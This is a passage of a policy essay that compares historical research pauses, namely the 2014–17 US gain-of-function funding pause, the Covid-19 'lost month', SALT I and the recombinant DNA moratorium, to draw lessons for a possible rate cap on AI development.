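Forty years later biologists tried another pause, with less success. In 2012 two teams showed that they could make a bird flu virus spread through the air between ferrets. Akst's *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research* reports that flu researchers agreed to a moratorium that lasted a year. The argument over the research continued after the moratorium ended. In October 2014, following a series of accidents at government laboratories, the US government stopped funding experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious in mammals.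 NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* says that the government would use the pause to weigh the risks and benefits and develop a policy.

An official advisory board on biosecurity led the review and made its recommendations in May 2016. The government took another 19 months to turn them into a framework for deciding which projects to fund. NIH lifted the pause the day the framework appeared, December 19, 2017. The process took 38 months, more than five times as long as the period between Berg's letter and Asilomar.

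The pause applied only to researchers seeking U.S. government funding. Foreign and privately funded laboratories could continue, and officials could make exceptions. The director of NIH later said that the pause had stopped 21 projects and that the agency had allowed 10 of them to resume before the pause ended.

Officials also had to decide which experiments the pause covered. *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*, by the campaign group U.S. Right to Know, describes an informal NIH committee that advised on this. NIH let work on hybrid coronaviruses in Wuhan proceed because it judged that the work fell outside its definition of gain-of-function research. Some of those viruses later proved more harmful to mice with human genes, and critics have disputed the decision ever since. An unnamed NIH official told Vanity Fair that since the moratorium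 everyone had "gone wink-wink" and done such research anyway, according to Mind Matters' *U.S. Moratorium(ish) on Gain-of-Function Research* (2021). One anonymous remark can't show how common evasion was. Auditors would face a similar dispute over definitions when separating AI capability research from safety research.

Experts welcomed the framework but told CIDRAP, a news service on infectious diseases, that it left important questions open, such as how to publish results responsibly. Officials used it to review only three projects in its first few years. The advisory board concluded in 2023 that the definitions were too narrow, and the government then had to redo much of the work it had finished.

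### The month after the Covid-19 alarm

Many countries had few or no known cases of Covid-19 when the World Health Organization (WHO) declared an international emergency on January 30, 2020. They had some time to prepare, much as a government would between a warning sign from AI and a disaster, though this was not a pause, since the virus kept spreading.

The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, an international panel that WHO set up to study the COVID-19 response, judged that most countries wasted the time they had to prepare. Its report *COVID-19* (2021) found that too many countries chose to "wait and see" instead of trying hard to contain the virus. The panel called February 2020 a "lost month", according to Health Policy Watch's *Sweeping Report on COVID Pandemic*. Many governments competed with one another for protective equipment and medicines instead of preparing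 their hospitals.

WHO could warn countries but could not make them act, and in many countries no official had a clear job to do when a warning came. South Korea did better partly because a MERS outbreak in 2015 had exposed its weaknesses. Its officials had since created a procedure for approving tests in an emergency. They met test makers on January 27 and approved the first test on February 4. In the United States, faulty kits delayed widespread testing for most of February.

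Vaccine developers also used the month. Moderna settled on its vaccine's design within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January, and shipped the first doses for human trials on February 24. Researchers who already had a method and a target made very fast progress, so those who lost the month were mainly people waiting for more evidence before choosing what to do.

Waiting was also unusually harmful. If infections in a country doubled every five days, a government that waited 30 days faced 64 times as many. The panel believed that vigorous action in February could have prevented a pandemic. That is hard to prove, because people without symptoms were already spreading the virus, but earlier action would have saved many lives even if it only slowed the spread. The law professor Lawrence Gostin complained to the Cyprus Mail that the panel had not assigned blame. Without names, other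 governments may find it harder to learn whose decisions wasted the time.

### What seems to separate used time from wasted time

| Case | Purpose of the time | Who had to use it | Were rivals bound? | What ended it | New at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I, 1972–77 | A fuller arms treaty | Negotiators and a White House panel | Yes, on launchers only | The five-year term | Draft terms and thousands more warheads |
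| Test moratorium, 1958–61 | A test ban | Diplomats, with help from seismologists | The three main powers, by promise | Soviet tests | Better detection and draft terms |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–76 | Safety rules | Berg's group, then NIH | Yes, by consent | Agreement at Asilomar | Guidelines and weakened bacteria |
| Virus funding pause, 2014–17 | A funding policy | An advisory board and officials | Only those with US funding | The new framework | A review process that soon needed revision |
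| Covid-19, February 2020 | Containment and preparation | Often nobody in particular | No | Widespread infection | Tests in some countries and a vaccine candidate |

The length of a pause explains little about what it achieved. Biologists agreed on workable rules in seven months, while SALT negotiators failed to finish a second arms treaty in five years. The lost month suggests that naming someone to do the work is necessary, but it wasn't sufficient for SALT, which had plenty of capable negotiators.

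A more important difference may be whether people had to finish certain work before the restriction ended. Berg's colleagues wanted to return to their experiments and had to agree on safety rules first. Virologists could not get their grants back until the government had a policy. The SALT freeze would lapse after five years even if the two sides agreed on nothing further, and each side could hope that its newer weapons would get it a better deal later. These cases support keeping a rate cap in place until specified work is complete.

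The funding pause shows the weakness of tying the end of a restriction to a document. People have a reason to produce the document, but not necessarily to make it good. Officials met the condition with a framework that the government's own advisers later found too narrow. A government that tied the end of a rate cap to new safety standards would need someone other than the companies waiting for the cap to end to judge whether the standards were good enough.

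The incentive to cheat also differed. A biologist who broke the moratorium would have had trouble publishing the results or getting credit for them, and so had little to gain, while a Soviet engineer who secretly prepared a test gave his country a real advantage. Competing AI companies are closer to the engineer's position, because they can profit from a better model without telling anyone how they made it.

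Five cases can't show which of these differences matters most, because several of them occur together in the same case. The recombinant DNA moratorium had a narrow task, organizers who wanted to finish, and no military rivals, and any one of those could explain its success. These are also famous cases, and a different five might suggest something else. A pause that prevented an accident would leave historians less to write about than one that failed and was followed by an arms race.

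The earlier cases also differed from AI in stakes and scale. Berg could gather much of his field in one conference center, and the worst outcome he feared was probably an epidemic. AI involves large companies, several governments and a lot of money, and some of the people asking for time fear extinction. Four of the cases also provide little evidence about slowing work down, because three were halts and one was a warning period. Only SALT capped a quantity while the work continued.

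None of these technologies improved itself during the pause. Soviet engineers took five years to raise the average number of warheads on a modern ICBM from 1 to 2.2. If the efficiency of AI software triples each year, a system under a fixed rate cap would make the same 2.2-fold gain in under nine months, and AI would do part of the work.
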